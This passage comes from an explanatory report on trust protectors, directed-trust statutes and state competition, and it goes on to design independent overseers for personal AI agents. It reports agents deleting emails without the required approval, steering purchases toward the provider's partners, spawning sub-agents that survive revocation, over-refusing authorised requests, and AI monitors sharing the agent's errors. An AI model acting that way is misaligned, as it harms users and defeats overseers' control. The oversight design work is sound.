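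Duress clauses can harm beneficiaries as well as creditors. Suppose Ruth Calder's deed had the Andersons' clauses and a second trustee in the Cook Islands. After the investment director sells the $1 million warehouse to his wife for $600,000, a grandchild persuades an American court to freeze the other assets. The freeze restricts the trustee's control of the property, so it is an event of duress if the protector considers it one. The American trust company then loses office and the Cook Islands trustee takes title to the assets, but the grandchild's order does not bind the new trustee.

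The Andersons' list of Excluded Persons covers claimants against a trustee, so read literally it might even include her. The protector could not then dismiss the new trustee for her benefit. A judge would probably resist that reading, but she would have to go to court in the Cook Islands to get a ruling.

The court there does supervise trustees. In 1997 it froze a trust at the request of an American doctor's wife and barred the trustees from removing any beneficiary. In the Andersons' case, the couple's resignation as protectors was valid, and the deed passed their powers to the trustee until someone filled the vacancy. The judge thought it wrong to let a trustee keep the veto over its own decisions, and planned to appoint a new protector. A grandchild with a good case might therefore win there, but her equal share of the $400,000 warehouse loss would be only $50,000, which would hardly justify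 hiring lawyers across the Pacific.

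## How US states compete for trust business

An American settlor can find trust law that suits her better than her own state's without going to the Cook Islands. She can put her trust under the law of South Dakota, Delaware or another state whose trust companies want the business.

### Choosing a state without moving there

A trust's situs is the place where the trustee administers it, and the law there governs most of how the trust runs, including the duties of directors and directed trustees. The deed usually names the state. Under section 3(b) of the Uniform Act, as the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted it, that choice is valid if any one of these links exists:

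- A trustee lives in the state or has its main office there.
- A trust director lives in the state or has its main office there.
- At least part of the administration takes place there.

Suppose Ruth lives in Ohio and wants the law of Florida, which has enacted the Act and allows 1,000-year trusts. She can appoint a trust company in Miami to hold title, keep the accounts and file the tax returns, while both directors keep working from Ohio. Under the uniform wording, she could keep an Ohio trust company if the protector, who is also a trust director, lived in Miami. Directed trusts make this practical because only the paperwork has to go to the other state, and the people who know the family and the pump business can stay where they are.

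A settlor who prefers a state with its own directed-trust statute, such as South Dakota, normally appoints a trust company there. She may not have to travel to meet its staff, because South Dakota's trust companies had 54 service offices in 23 states in 2025, according to the South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026).

An existing trust can also move, but the Act covers only decisions made after the move. If the Calder trust moved a month after the investment director sold the warehouse to his wife, the new state's version of the Act would not apply to the sale.

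Even when a trust names a state's law, a court elsewhere may apply its own, as a Florida bankruptcy court did to Joseph Rensin's trust in Belize. In July 2026 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved a Uniform Conflict of Laws in Trusts and Estates Act. According to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026), the act is meant to give courts a clear framework for disputes that involve several jurisdictions. It will have no effect in a state until the legislature enacts it.

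### What a state gains

State treasuries get little from trust business. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, point out that no state charges a fee for creating a private trust, and that several of the leading states do not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. The money goes to local trust companies and lawyers, who therefore have a reason to lobby for laws that attract trusts. The Vermont Legislature's *H.350 (Act 104)* (2024) records that when the state considered the Uniform Act, the president of its bankers' association testified to at least two committees, though a probate judge and several lawyers also testified.

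The number of trust companies in South Dakota, a small state, has grown from one to 114, according to a chart from the state's Division of Banking. Of these, 69 are public and 45 are private. The total is down from 118 at the end of 2023.

Changes in South Dakota's trust assets are harder to interpret because state officials attributed the swings largely to cryptocurrency prices. A jump in the total therefore does not show that more families are moving their trusts to the state. SDPB, the state's public broadcaster, reported in *Banking officials expect trust assets to jump this year* (December 2024) that the assets grew by $76 billion during 2023, while an earlier SDPB report had put the increase at just under $100 billion. Even the lower figure is four times the $19 billion that Sitkoff and Schanzenbach give as the average state's total reported trust assets in 2003.

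### The 2005 study

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's Yale Law Journal article was the first empirical study of this competition within the United States. It concerns the Rule Against Perpetuities, the old limit on how long a trust can last. The Rule required an interest in a trust to become certain no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. By the end of 2004, twenty states had abolished the Rule for trusts.

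A federal tax reform of 1986 gave states a reason to abolish the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last. The reform let each person put a limited sum into a trust free of federal wealth transfer taxes, and the sum and its growth stayed free of them for as long as the trust lasted. Only a state without the Rule could offer this advantage forever. At 5 percent annual growth, $1 million in such a trust would become $131.5 million in a century. If the family instead owned the money outright and paid a 40 percent tax at each of four deaths, it would have about $17 million.

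Sitkoff and Schanzenbach measured the movement of trust money, which many scholars had assumed was impossible because trusts are private and unregistered. They used state totals from the annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees make to federal banking authorities. They then compared the change in trust assets in states that abolished the Rule with the change over the same years in states that kept it. For example, if assets rose by $9 billion in the states that abolished it and by $3 billion in the others, they would attribute the $6 billion difference to abolition. They also controlled for economic conditions and other changes in state law.

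They found that abolishing the Rule raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 percent, and its average account size by about $200,000. Seventeen states had abolished the Rule in the period they studied, so they inferred that roughly $100 billion had moved by 2003, about a tenth of all trust assets reported to the federal authorities. In Open Legal Blog Archive's *2021 legislative update backstories part 1* (2021), a Florida lawyer cites their estimate that this money might generate as much as $1 billion a year in trustees' fees.

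Sitkoff and Schanzenbach describe the $100 billion as only a point estimate, and the true figure may well be lower. If the money came from states that kept the Rule, those states' totals fell while the others' rose, so the gap between the two groups grew by more than the amount that moved. For example, if 17 states gained equally and the other 33 lost equally, a gap of $6 billion would mean that each of the 17 gained about $4 billion, or $67 billion in all, which is still a large movement. The data also leave out trusts run by individuals, since only institutions file the reports.

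State income tax made a large difference. States that taxed trust funds from elsewhere saw no observable increase in trust business after abolishing the Rule. This makes sense because a settlor trying to avoid federal tax is unlikely to accept a new state tax. If the Calder trust gained $10 million on a sale of shares, a 5 percent state tax would cost it $500,000.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's *Perpetuities or Taxes* (2006) later tested whether settlors wanted to control their property for longer. It examined the years before Congress introduced the federal tax on transfers that skip a generation, and found that abolishing the Rule Against Perpetuities had brought states no extra trust business. The desire for control does not seem to have moved much money without the tax advantage.

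None of this measures the effect of directed-trust statutes. The study's results on laws that let settlors shield their own money from creditors were indeterminate. The study is good evidence that settlors and their advisers will choose another state to save tax, but whether they would do so to get a protector with fewer duties is an open question.

### What six states allow

According to Greenleaf Trust, South Dakota, Nevada, Delaware and Tennessee are among the main competitors for directed trusts, and its own state, Michigan, is stricter on most points. New Hampshire combines light and strict rules.

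| Question | More permissive | Less permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Must the overseer be a fiduciary? | Delaware, Nevada and South Dakota: not always | Michigan and New Hampshire: yes, whatever the deed provides |
| When is a trustee liable for obeying a direction? | Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota: never, on a literal reading | Delaware: for willful misconduct. Michigan: for fraud or collusion |
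| Which companies may be overseers? | New Hampshire, South Dakota and Tennessee: a corporation or limited liability company | Michigan: only a company that may exercise trust powers there |
| What powers does the overseer have beyond those in the deed? | South Dakota: default powers listed in the statute | Michigan: powers appropriate to those in the deed. Delaware: none by implication |

South Dakota is on the permissive side of every row in the table and has a large trust industry, but the table cannot show that one caused the other. The state also has no limit on how long a trust can last and no state income tax on trusts, and a Wells Fargo advertisement that Sitkoff and Schanzenbach cite promoted it for both reasons.

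Michigan's rule on companies may matter because beneficiaries are more likely to collect a judgment against a company that a state has authorized to run trusts. Such a company is more likely to have capital and insurance than one that a family friend recently formed.

The number of states that have enacted the Uniform Act is a limited guide to their law, since it includes Michigan, which has its own standard for trustee liability. A May 2026 note from Greenleaf Trust gives 17 enactments, plus 19 states with some version of the Act. The first figure looks too low. The District of Columbia Uniform Law Commission's *Request for introduction of the Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2023* (2023) already counted 16 states in March 2023. California followed that October (CalMatters, *California Uniform Directed Trust Act*, 2023), Vermont in May 2024, and Oklahoma also in 2024 (Oklahoma Bar Association,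 *Oklahoma Enacts Seven Uniform Acts in 2024*). With the District of Columbia, that makes at least 20 jurisdictions, the same total as in October 2025.

### New laws in 2025 and 2026

The D.C. Council's *Uniform Directed Trust Amendment Act of 2024* (2024), which the Council expected to take effect in March 2025, follows the uniform text closely on directors and directed trustees. It also helps departing trustees limit their liability. A trustee that resigns or loses office may send the beneficiaries two years of accounts and a statement that it knows of no undisclosed facts that could support a claim. A beneficiary who receives these and does not object in writing within 120 days can no longer sue the trustee for breach of trust, so a beneficiary who does not read them may lose a valid claim.

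Delaware's governor signed its latest changes on July 23, 2026, and they apply to trusts regardless of when they were created. The most useful change for overseers concerns vacancies. According to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), the current beneficiaries and those next in line can now appoint a trustee or adviser by unanimous consent if the deed provides no workable way to do so. If the deed gives the choice to someone who ignores a required appointment for 60 days after receiving notice, the beneficiaries can make it instead. In the X Trusts, by contrast, the trustees could fill a vacancy in the office that oversaw them. The Delaware rule gives the choice to the people the overseer protects, although a single beneficiary can block it.

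Under the same act, two people who share a power must agree before using it, unless the deed provides otherwise. The act also requires a trustee or adviser to tell beneficiaries before taking full pay in addition to the costs of "well-being programs" for them, unless the deed expressly allows that pay without notice.

Kansas went much further. Under section 11 of the Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2590* (2026), a deed may "expand, restrict, eliminate or otherwise vary" the general law on fiduciaries and trusts. Among other things, it may change a fiduciary's duties and standard of care, the duty to diversify, the grounds for removal, and the beneficiaries' right to know about their interest. The deed cannot excuse a fiduciary's own willful misconduct or stop a court from removing a fiduciary for it.

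A deed may, for example, keep a beneficiary uninformed until a certain age, while a "designated representative" can act for her and bind her. Suppose the Calder trust were in Kansas and Ruth's deed kept her grandchildren uninformed until age 35, with her brother as their representative. The investment director sells the warehouse to his wife, and the trust company sends the brother a report disclosing the sale, which he files without reading. The time limit for suing can start when he receives the report, so the eldest grandchild, now 24, may lose her claim before she learns that the trust exists. She could try to sue her great-uncle, because the act presumes that a representative is a fiduciary, but the deed may have reduced his duties.

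Secrecy can be sensible, since some parents do not want a 19-year-old to know that she will be rich. Kansas could have required every representative to be independent of the settlor, but it does so only when the settlor appoints one because the deed has not produced one. The act also requires a corporate trustee to keep a physical presence in Kansas if it serves a trust that varies the right to information. This may help a beneficiary who wants to sue there, and it keeps the business in the state.

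### Whether competition improves the law

Supporters of competition argue that it is reasonable to let a settlor choose the rules for her gift, since she could have given the beneficiaries nothing. They add that most settlors care about their grandchildren and have good reason to avoid a state whose law would let a trustee cheat those grandchildren, so states that want trust business have to write clear and workable statutes. Delaware's rule on vacancies supports the argument, because it spares families a lawsuit and leaves nobody worse off. Michigan and New Hampshire also show that competition has not forced every state to let a trust deed release its overseers from fiduciary duty.

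Critics reply that the settlor chooses the state but the beneficiaries bear the risk. Shareholders who dislike the law of the state where their company is incorporated can sell their shares, but beneficiaries usually can't sell their interests, and some may not be born when the settlor signs the deed. The settlor also relies on lawyers and trust companies for advice on which state to use, and trust companies benefit from lighter duties. Because the state treasury gains so little, those who collect the fees are likely to be the ones lobbying for new trust laws.

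We think the critics are right about rules that reduce liability or keep beneficiaries uninformed, and that the defenders are right about most of the rest. Competition to lower taxes and make vacancies easier to fill tends to help settlors, trustees and beneficiaries. But beneficiaries who do not know that a trust exists cannot complain about its terms. A trustee with less liability may charge lower fees, but a beneficiary cannot judge whether the bargain is fair unless she knows how much she is saving. The 2005 study counted assets and did not examine how beneficiaries fared, so it cannot settle the dispute.

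Public supervision provides some of the oversight that beneficiaries cannot, and it does not depend on a beneficiary discovering a problem and paying a lawyer. In 2025, South Dakota had 22 trust examiners, up from 8 in 2015, and they carried out 46 examinations. The Division of Banking's latest ratings put 10 of the 69 public trust companies below satisfactory. But an examiner checking a trust company may not notice that a director with no fiduciary duty has sold a building too cheaply.

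A settlor can use one state's tax advantages without settling for the minimum duties its law imposes. The Uniform Act lets a deed add to the duties of both the director and the directed trustee, so Ruth could choose Florida for its long trusts and still make the trust company report every sale made to a director's relative. If someone can later transfer the trust to another state, the deed should require the protector's written consent to the transfer and provide that the added duties go with the trust.

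## A protector-style overseer for a personal AI agent

A court can order a careless trustee to repay the money it lost, but it can't order a personal AI agent to do so, even though the agent may also spend its user's money and handle private records. A personal AI agent is software that receives a goal, such as booking a holiday, and chooses and carries out the steps itself. OpenAI released its first, Operator, on January 23, 2025 (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). It could order groceries and book flights through a web browser. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others have since built agents into their browsers and apps.

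Suppose Ruth Calder's brother Martin, who is 78, uses an agent to shop, pay bills, book travel and sort his email. Unlike Ruth's youngest grandchildren, he can complain when something goes wrong, but only if he notices it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what he asked for within his budget and never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

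An independent overseer would be someone other than Martin or the agent's provider, with power to stop, check or limit the agent. Nobody appears to have proposed a protector as such for a personal AI agent, but most of the parts exist in technical designs, legal proposals or commercial products.

### The five powers in practice

Each of a protector's usual powers has a rough equivalent, but something outside the agent has to enforce it.

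| Power | What Martin's overseer could do | What has to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Cut off the agent's access and move Martin to another provider | Every bank, shop and account that accepts the agent |
| Consent | Approve or refuse certain actions in advance | A payment service or account that holds the action until approval arrives |
| Direct | Decide how much money and which records the agent receives | The bank or record keeper, which gives the agent no access of its own |
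| Amend | Change the agent's limits and permitted tasks | A permissions file that the agent cannot edit |
| Information | Receive logs and alerts | Records from the bank and the sellers as well as from the agent |

#### Removal

Replacing a trustee means transferring title to the property, whereas replacing an agent means withdrawing its access, which can be difficult. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that an agent now presents the credentials its user shared with it, so a bank sees only the user. To cut off Martin's agent, his overseer would have to change all his passwords.

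South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a better method. The user signs a "delegation token", a digital permit that identifies the user and the agent and can state what the agent may do. The permit can carry an expiry date and an address where a bank or shop can check whether the user has revoked it. If Martin's permits expired every 30 days, the agent would lose its access even if the overseer forgot to act. But revoking a permit early blocks the agent only at services that check for revocation.

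The overseer also has to find every permit. Kolt notes that some agents can create other agents to help them, and stopping the first may not stop the rest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system that keeps access to a shared agent open while at least one independent authorization remains valid. That suits an office where two managers use the same agent, but an overseer who canceled one of Martin's two permits could think she had finished while access remained open.

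She should also notify the sellers Martin uses regularly. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal can bind a principal if the other side reasonably believed the agent was authorized to make it. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will adapt such doctrines to AI agents, so notifying the sellers is an easy precaution.

The threat of removal is weaker against an AI agent than against a trustee. Ruth's trust company stood to lose $200,000 a year in fees, but software earns no fees. Kolt doubts that rewards and penalties can work on AI agents, and cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that programming software to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. The provider can lose revenue, but one user's $20 monthly subscription is worth only $240 a year. An overseer acting for 50,000 users could threaten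 to move $12 million a year, which would matter to a provider.

#### Consent

Genasci Smith and colleagues recount a February 2026 report by a security researcher at Meta, who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails anyway. A consent power requires something outside the agent that can hold the action back, which an instruction to wait doesn't provide. If Martin wants his overseer to approve a $900 flight, the payment service has to refuse the charge until she does.

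Part of the technology for such an overseer already exists. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed authorization to one transaction using a hash, a short code computed from the transaction's contents. If a fare rises from $900 to $950, the code changes and the authorization no longer matches. An overseer's approval could work the same way, as a second signature that the payment service requires.

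The technical proposal closest to an outsider's consent power comes from South and colleagues, who suggest that a system could prompt "a user or another authority" to confirm a risky action. The rest of their discussion, however, concerns the user.

A limit on single payments is easy to get around, even by accident. With a $200 limit, an agent can buy $570 of garden furniture in three orders of $190 without needing approval. *Provable Authority* proposes a system that checks each payment against both a single-payment limit and a running total before issuing a single-use permission.

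#### Direction

A person with a power to direct controls the money or the data itself. Ruth's daughter, for example, might manage Martin's savings and put $1,500 a month on a card for the agent. The agent has no access to the savings account, so it can spend only what is on the card, however badly it malfunctions. Someone who holds Martin's medical file could release a vaccination record for a travel booking and withhold the rest.

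Typing orders to the agent is a weaker form of direction. Riedl and Desai report that OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. An overseer who typed instructions into Martin's account would have no more authority than Martin, and the platform could still tell the agent to favor certain sellers.

As in a trust, direction is riskier to hand out than consent, because Ruth's daughter could pay herself from the savings account.

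#### Amendment

An agent's mandate is the list of what it may do. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for a Stanford project, puts the mandate in a separate file that lists spending limits, approved sellers, exclusions and preferences. Such a file is useful only if the agent cannot rewrite it.

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) builds that restriction into a design for people with dementia who live at home. The agent can propose a step, but only an authenticated change that a person has approved can alter the care plan, contact list or consent record. The system numbers each version and does not let a change based on an old version overwrite a newer one. This guards against an error like that of a trust officer who reads only the original deed and misses a later amendment.

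South and colleagues suggest that software could translate plain instructions into strict rules, which the user then reviews. They warn that a reviewer may miss a mistake in the translation. If Martin writes that the agent may buy "things for the house", the rules might let it buy a sofa.

We would let Martin's overseer lower a limit on her own but require his agreement to raise one, because a limit that is too low is usually only a nuisance. She should never be able to add herself or her family to the list of people the agent may pay.

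#### Information

The agent's own summary is a poor basis for checking the agent. Google's protocol returns receipts, and South and colleagues' permits can include addresses for logs, so the overseer could compare the agent's account with records from the parties it deals with.

Even a complete set of receipts would not show the $425 offer in Riedl and Desai's example. The law firm ZwillGen argues more generally that reviewing outcomes is a good way to audit accuracy but not loyalty. The log would have to list the offers the agent rejected, or the overseer would have to repeat a few of the agent's searches each month.

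The logs also put Martin's privacy at risk. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many accounts can infer illness, cognitive decline or money trouble that its user never disclosed, and anyone who reads the full log could do the same. The Uniform Act's rule for trust directors is a sensible model because it limits shared information to what relates to each person's job. The overseer can review most purchases by seeing the seller, the amount and the alternatives, without reading Martin's emails.

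### What others have proposed

Most proposals would require the companies behind the agents to be loyal to users, rather than add an outsider to watch them. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers in high-stakes fields such as finance and health care. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties, stop steering users toward their own products at the users' expense, and use users' data only for the task unless the user agrees otherwise. They would also need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. The brief rejects requiring consent for every action because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Because the consent comes from the user, it does little to protect someone who approves whatever appears on the screen.

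Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would have providers register with the Federal Trade Commission and bar agents from benefiting at the user's expense. This is closer to South Dakota's examination of trust companies than to a protector, because the regulator would supervise providers rather than review what Martin's agent did last week.

Congress may be slow to act, as an earlier proposal suggests. Some scholars wanted to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries" toward their users, but the idea never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks attributes this to a poor fit with platforms, which lacked a defined purpose and a real delegation from users, rather than to a flaw in the fiduciary idea. An agent that Martin has told to pay his bills has both, so the argument for imposing a duty on it is stronger.

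Greenwood proposes that companies offering agents accept specific duties by contract, without waiting for Congress to act. In April 2026 he surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. He wrote 47 scenarios to test whether an agent keeps to the duties he proposes. He then gave the contract to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had a second model judge its answers. The small model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. One kind of failure was refusing a request the user had authorized, much as an overcautious protector blocks a sound proposal. Greenwood warns against reading the scores as broad evidence, because he chose the scenarios himself and did not measure how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs.

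Riedl and Desai would train agents to be loyal and to disclose whom they act for, and they count on existing safeguards to correct many mistakes. One is the chargeback, in which a card issuer reverses a payment. A chargeback can help if the agent buys the wrong item, but it is unlikely to recover the extra $25 in their example, because the seller delivered what it promised. A related article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and argues against applying it directly to software. It is useful to read a protector's powers the same way.

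*Loyal Agents*, a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the American nonprofit Consumer Reports, plans an open rating service for agents. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* asks whether people would value a "Loyal Agent" trustmark. Either could help an overseer choose a provider, but a rating describes how a product performed in tests and cannot show whether Martin's agent overpaid for a hotel.

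Businesses can already buy software that supervises other AI agents, which Gartner (2025), a technology research firm, calls "guardian agents". Gartner divides them into reviewers, which check content; monitors, which track actions; and "protectors", which automatically adjust or block actions. By February 2026 the market was large enough for Gartner to publish its first guide to it, according to The Hacker News (2026). Despite the name, these protectors are programs with no duties under trust law. The company that buys a guardian agent usually also runs the agents being supervised, so the guardian protects the company and not its customers.

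*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) suggests regulating an advanced AI agent like a UK authorised unit trust, a type of investment fund. A licensed operator would act as fiduciary and a regulator could suspend the agent, but the user would choose neither. The paper also says that duties attach to the trust itself, although the trustee ordinarily bears them. Trust advisers worry about AI inside directed trusts. An article in Family Wealth Report describes a trustee that uses an AI investment platform under a director who is not a fiduciary, and raises the question of who would be accountable for a loss. The same gap exists without AI when the director has no duties and the trustee is protected.

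Medda and Gong's design is the closest to a protector's. Some actions need a named person's signed approval, and the software cannot carry out others at all. Changing a patient's medication, for example, always requires a professional. A relative who spots a problem can open a review but cannot change the rules. In 18 simulated cases, their system met every requirement, while two simpler systems met two and one. Medda and Gong derived the cases from the same requirements that shaped the design and used no patient data. The result shows that the software follows its rules, but it does not show that patients are better off.

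### Who could serve, and what they would owe

No statute creates the office of overseer for an AI agent. The Uniform Directed Trust Act applies only to powers over a trust, so it does not cover Martin's arrangement. In the United States, the overseer's duty depends mainly on agency law and on what the overseer agreed to.

#### A relative

Ruth's daughter knows her uncle and would do the job without pay. Many relatives want such a role. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), a study of older adults with and without cognitive impairment, caregivers wanted control of the agent because they felt ultimately responsible, and several wanted to make the final decision. Most of the older adults with memory problems wanted the agent to take an active part in their health decisions, so the two groups may disagree on how much a relative should decide.

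Kolt quotes the standard American definition of agency, under which a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control becomes a fiduciary. If Ruth's daughter accepts the role on those terms, she owes Martin loyalty. That duty matters because she may inherit from him, so every holiday she refuses to approve could leave her more. A relative who only receives alerts and has promised nothing probably owes him very little.

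Like the protector in *McLean*, a relative who accepts the role may have no duty to look for problems, so Martin should write down what he expects the relative to do, such as read the log every Sunday.

Agency law also lets a principal dismiss his agent. If a fraudster persuades Martin to send $5,000 and his niece refuses consent, Martin can remove her and pay. A seven-day delay before her dismissal takes effect would give him time to think, but only if the bank agrees to apply it. An ordinary agency normally ends if the principal loses mental capacity, so Martin should appoint her in a durable power of attorney, which continues. The power should not give her control of everything on the day of a diagnosis. Medda and Gong point out that capacity can fluctuate, and that the law in England and Wales assesses it separately for each decision.

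For a large sum, Martin could put the money in a trust and require the trustee to get the overseer's consent before refilling the agent's card. If his state has enacted the Uniform Act, she would then be a trust director with a trustee's duties. This arrangement would cost far too much for a grocery budget.

#### A professional

A lawyer or accountant already owes clients professional duties and usually has insurance. According to ZwillGen, the licensed professional is the only person in the current system who owes the client loyalty directly, while the firm is responsible for supervision and the toolmaker for defects. A professional who screens Martin's transactions with software would probably remain responsible for the result. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, a law review article, takes the same view of trustees who use AI tools. The drawbacks are the fee and, sometimes, hidden conflicts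 of interest. For example, a professional who earns commissions for recommending the agent's provider is a poor choice to decide whether Martin should leave it.

#### A nonprofit

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit, runs Permission Slip, a service that acts as its users' authorized agent. An organization like this could oversee thousands of agents, notice patterns that no single family would see, and threaten to move many customers at once. But nonprofit status does not create a fiduciary duty. Greenwood found that Consumer Reports' own user agreement disclaims any "fiduciary, contractually implied or other relationship" with users.

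Martin would need a contract that imposes specific duties. Greenwood shows that companies sign such contracts when customers insist. For example, software firms that serve lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because otherwise clients might lose the legal privilege that keeps their communications with their lawyers secret.

#### Another AI system

Software can check 300 actions a month without tiring. It cannot owe Martin a duty, though, because it is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages, as Genasci Smith and colleagues explain. He would have to claim against the company that sold the software, whose terms may exclude the claim. Kolt adds that an AI monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it watches. If both run on the same model, a web page that tricks one may trick the other. We think an AI system is more useful for picking out the few actions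 that need a person's decision than for holding the protector's powers.

### How much reviewing the job takes

Suppose Martin's agent takes 300 actions a month, and a professional overseer who charges $100 an hour needs five minutes to check each one.

| Which actions need approval | Number a month | Time a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those above $200 (4 percent) | 12 | 1 hour | $100 |
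| Those above $50 (40 percent) | 120 | 10 hours | $1,000 |
| All of them | 300 | 25 hours | $2,500 |

Lowering the limit from $200 to $50 adds 108 reviews and $900 in costs a month. If those 108 purchases average $100, the extra reviews pay for themselves only if they prevent more than $900 of losses, equal to the full price of nine purchases, or one in 12. Few people would keep an agent that wasted that much money. Martin can also return some unwanted goods, so the reviews would save him even less.

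Carefully reviewing all 120 requests would take an unpaid niece nine more hours a month than reviewing 12, which would take an hour. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant requests without properly reading them. If she spent 30 seconds on each of the 120 requests, she would also finish in an hour. The report later covers evidence on whether even careful reviewers catch an agent's mistakes.

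The $200 limit leaves 288 actions without review, which could in theory cost almost $57,600 in total. A monthly cap of $3,000 that the payment service enforces would remove most of that risk and take none of the overseer's time until the agent reached it.

Money limits also miss harmful actions that cost nothing, as when the Meta researcher's agent deleted emails. Some actions should therefore need approval from Martin's overseer whatever their price, such as permanently deleting files, sharing medical records, paying someone for the first time and signing a contract that renews automatically. If there are six of these a month in addition to the 12 large payments, she has 18 reviews, which take an hour and a half. A relative could reasonably do that, and someone with Martin's savings might be able to afford a professional at $150 a month.

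The overseer will sometimes be unreachable, for example on a plane or in the hospital. Medda and Gong insist that a system meant to avoid hospital admissions must never get in the way of a necessary one, and a consent rule can do similar harm if it delays a prescription. Martin's mandate should approve his regular medicines and utility bills in advance, up to a fixed amount for each. Any other request that the overseer has not answered within 24 hours should go to a named substitute. If the substitute does not answer either, the purchase should wait.

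## Whether split powers and independent checks work for AI agents

Martin Calder's overseer protects him only if she notices problems that his shopping agent and its provider miss. She probably won't if she relies on software that makes the same mistakes as the agent, has no time to read the log, or never hears that something went wrong. The best evidence on these points comes from tests of language models, the systems that agents run on, and from incidents at AI companies in 2026. Little of it concerns personal agents, so it applies to Martin only by analogy.

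### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer misses a share q of an agent's harmful actions, and a second reviewer misses the same share. The share that gets past both is:

q² + r × q(1 − q)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same actions. The first term is the chance that both would miss an action if their misses were unrelated. The second term, the covariance, is how much the correlation adds to that chance.

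If each reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful actions, one reviewer lets through 100 of every 1,000. Two reviewers together let through 10 if the correlation between their misses, r, is 0, and 55 if r is 0.5. The problem remains with more accurate reviewers. If each misses 1 percent and r is still 0.5, both miss 0.505 percent, so the second reviewer catches only about half of what the first one missed.

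A mediocre reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's can therefore help more than an excellent one who tends to make the same mistakes. A reviewer who misses half of all harmful actions, independently of the first, would cut the share missed from 10 percent to 5 percent, slightly better than the 5.5 percent above.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make different mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced the same answer 33 and 13 percent of the time. Two models from the same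 company agreed more often, by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more with each other, even across companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms filling the same job. Each firm picked a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the models' rankings had been unrelated. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt wrong for the job, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could not rely on the other 19 to correct the mistake.

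None of these percentages is the r in the formula. The 60 percent is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r depends on how often both are wrong at the same time. Part of the agreement may also have nothing to do with how companies build their models, because some questions have a tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to that of an AI overseer. Nine models acted as judges, marking written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The paper separately measured how similar each judge's answers were to those of each model it marked, using a multiple-choice version of the questions and adjusting for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them,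 with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Part of that reflects real quality, because a capable judge also resembles other capable models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

In one example, a large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model right 67 percent of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

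Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on answers from smaller, weaker models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The larger model improved more when the two differed more, so a weaker model can supply knowledge that a stronger one lacks. An AI reviewer can therefore be useful to Martin if it differs enough from his agent, but a different brand name is weak evidence that it does. His niece probably differs more from the agent than another model would.

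Both studies used exam questions, and their models are now more than a year old. Newer models may behave differently, though Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models improved.

### Reviewing at the agent's speed

A person who reviews a machine's work may adopt its mistakes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience scored about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced scored 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent.

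Approving a hotel booking is easier than reading a mammogram, so the effect on Martin's niece may be smaller. She is also much less expert than a radiologist. An easy precaution would be for her to decide what a trip should cost before she sees the agent's choice.

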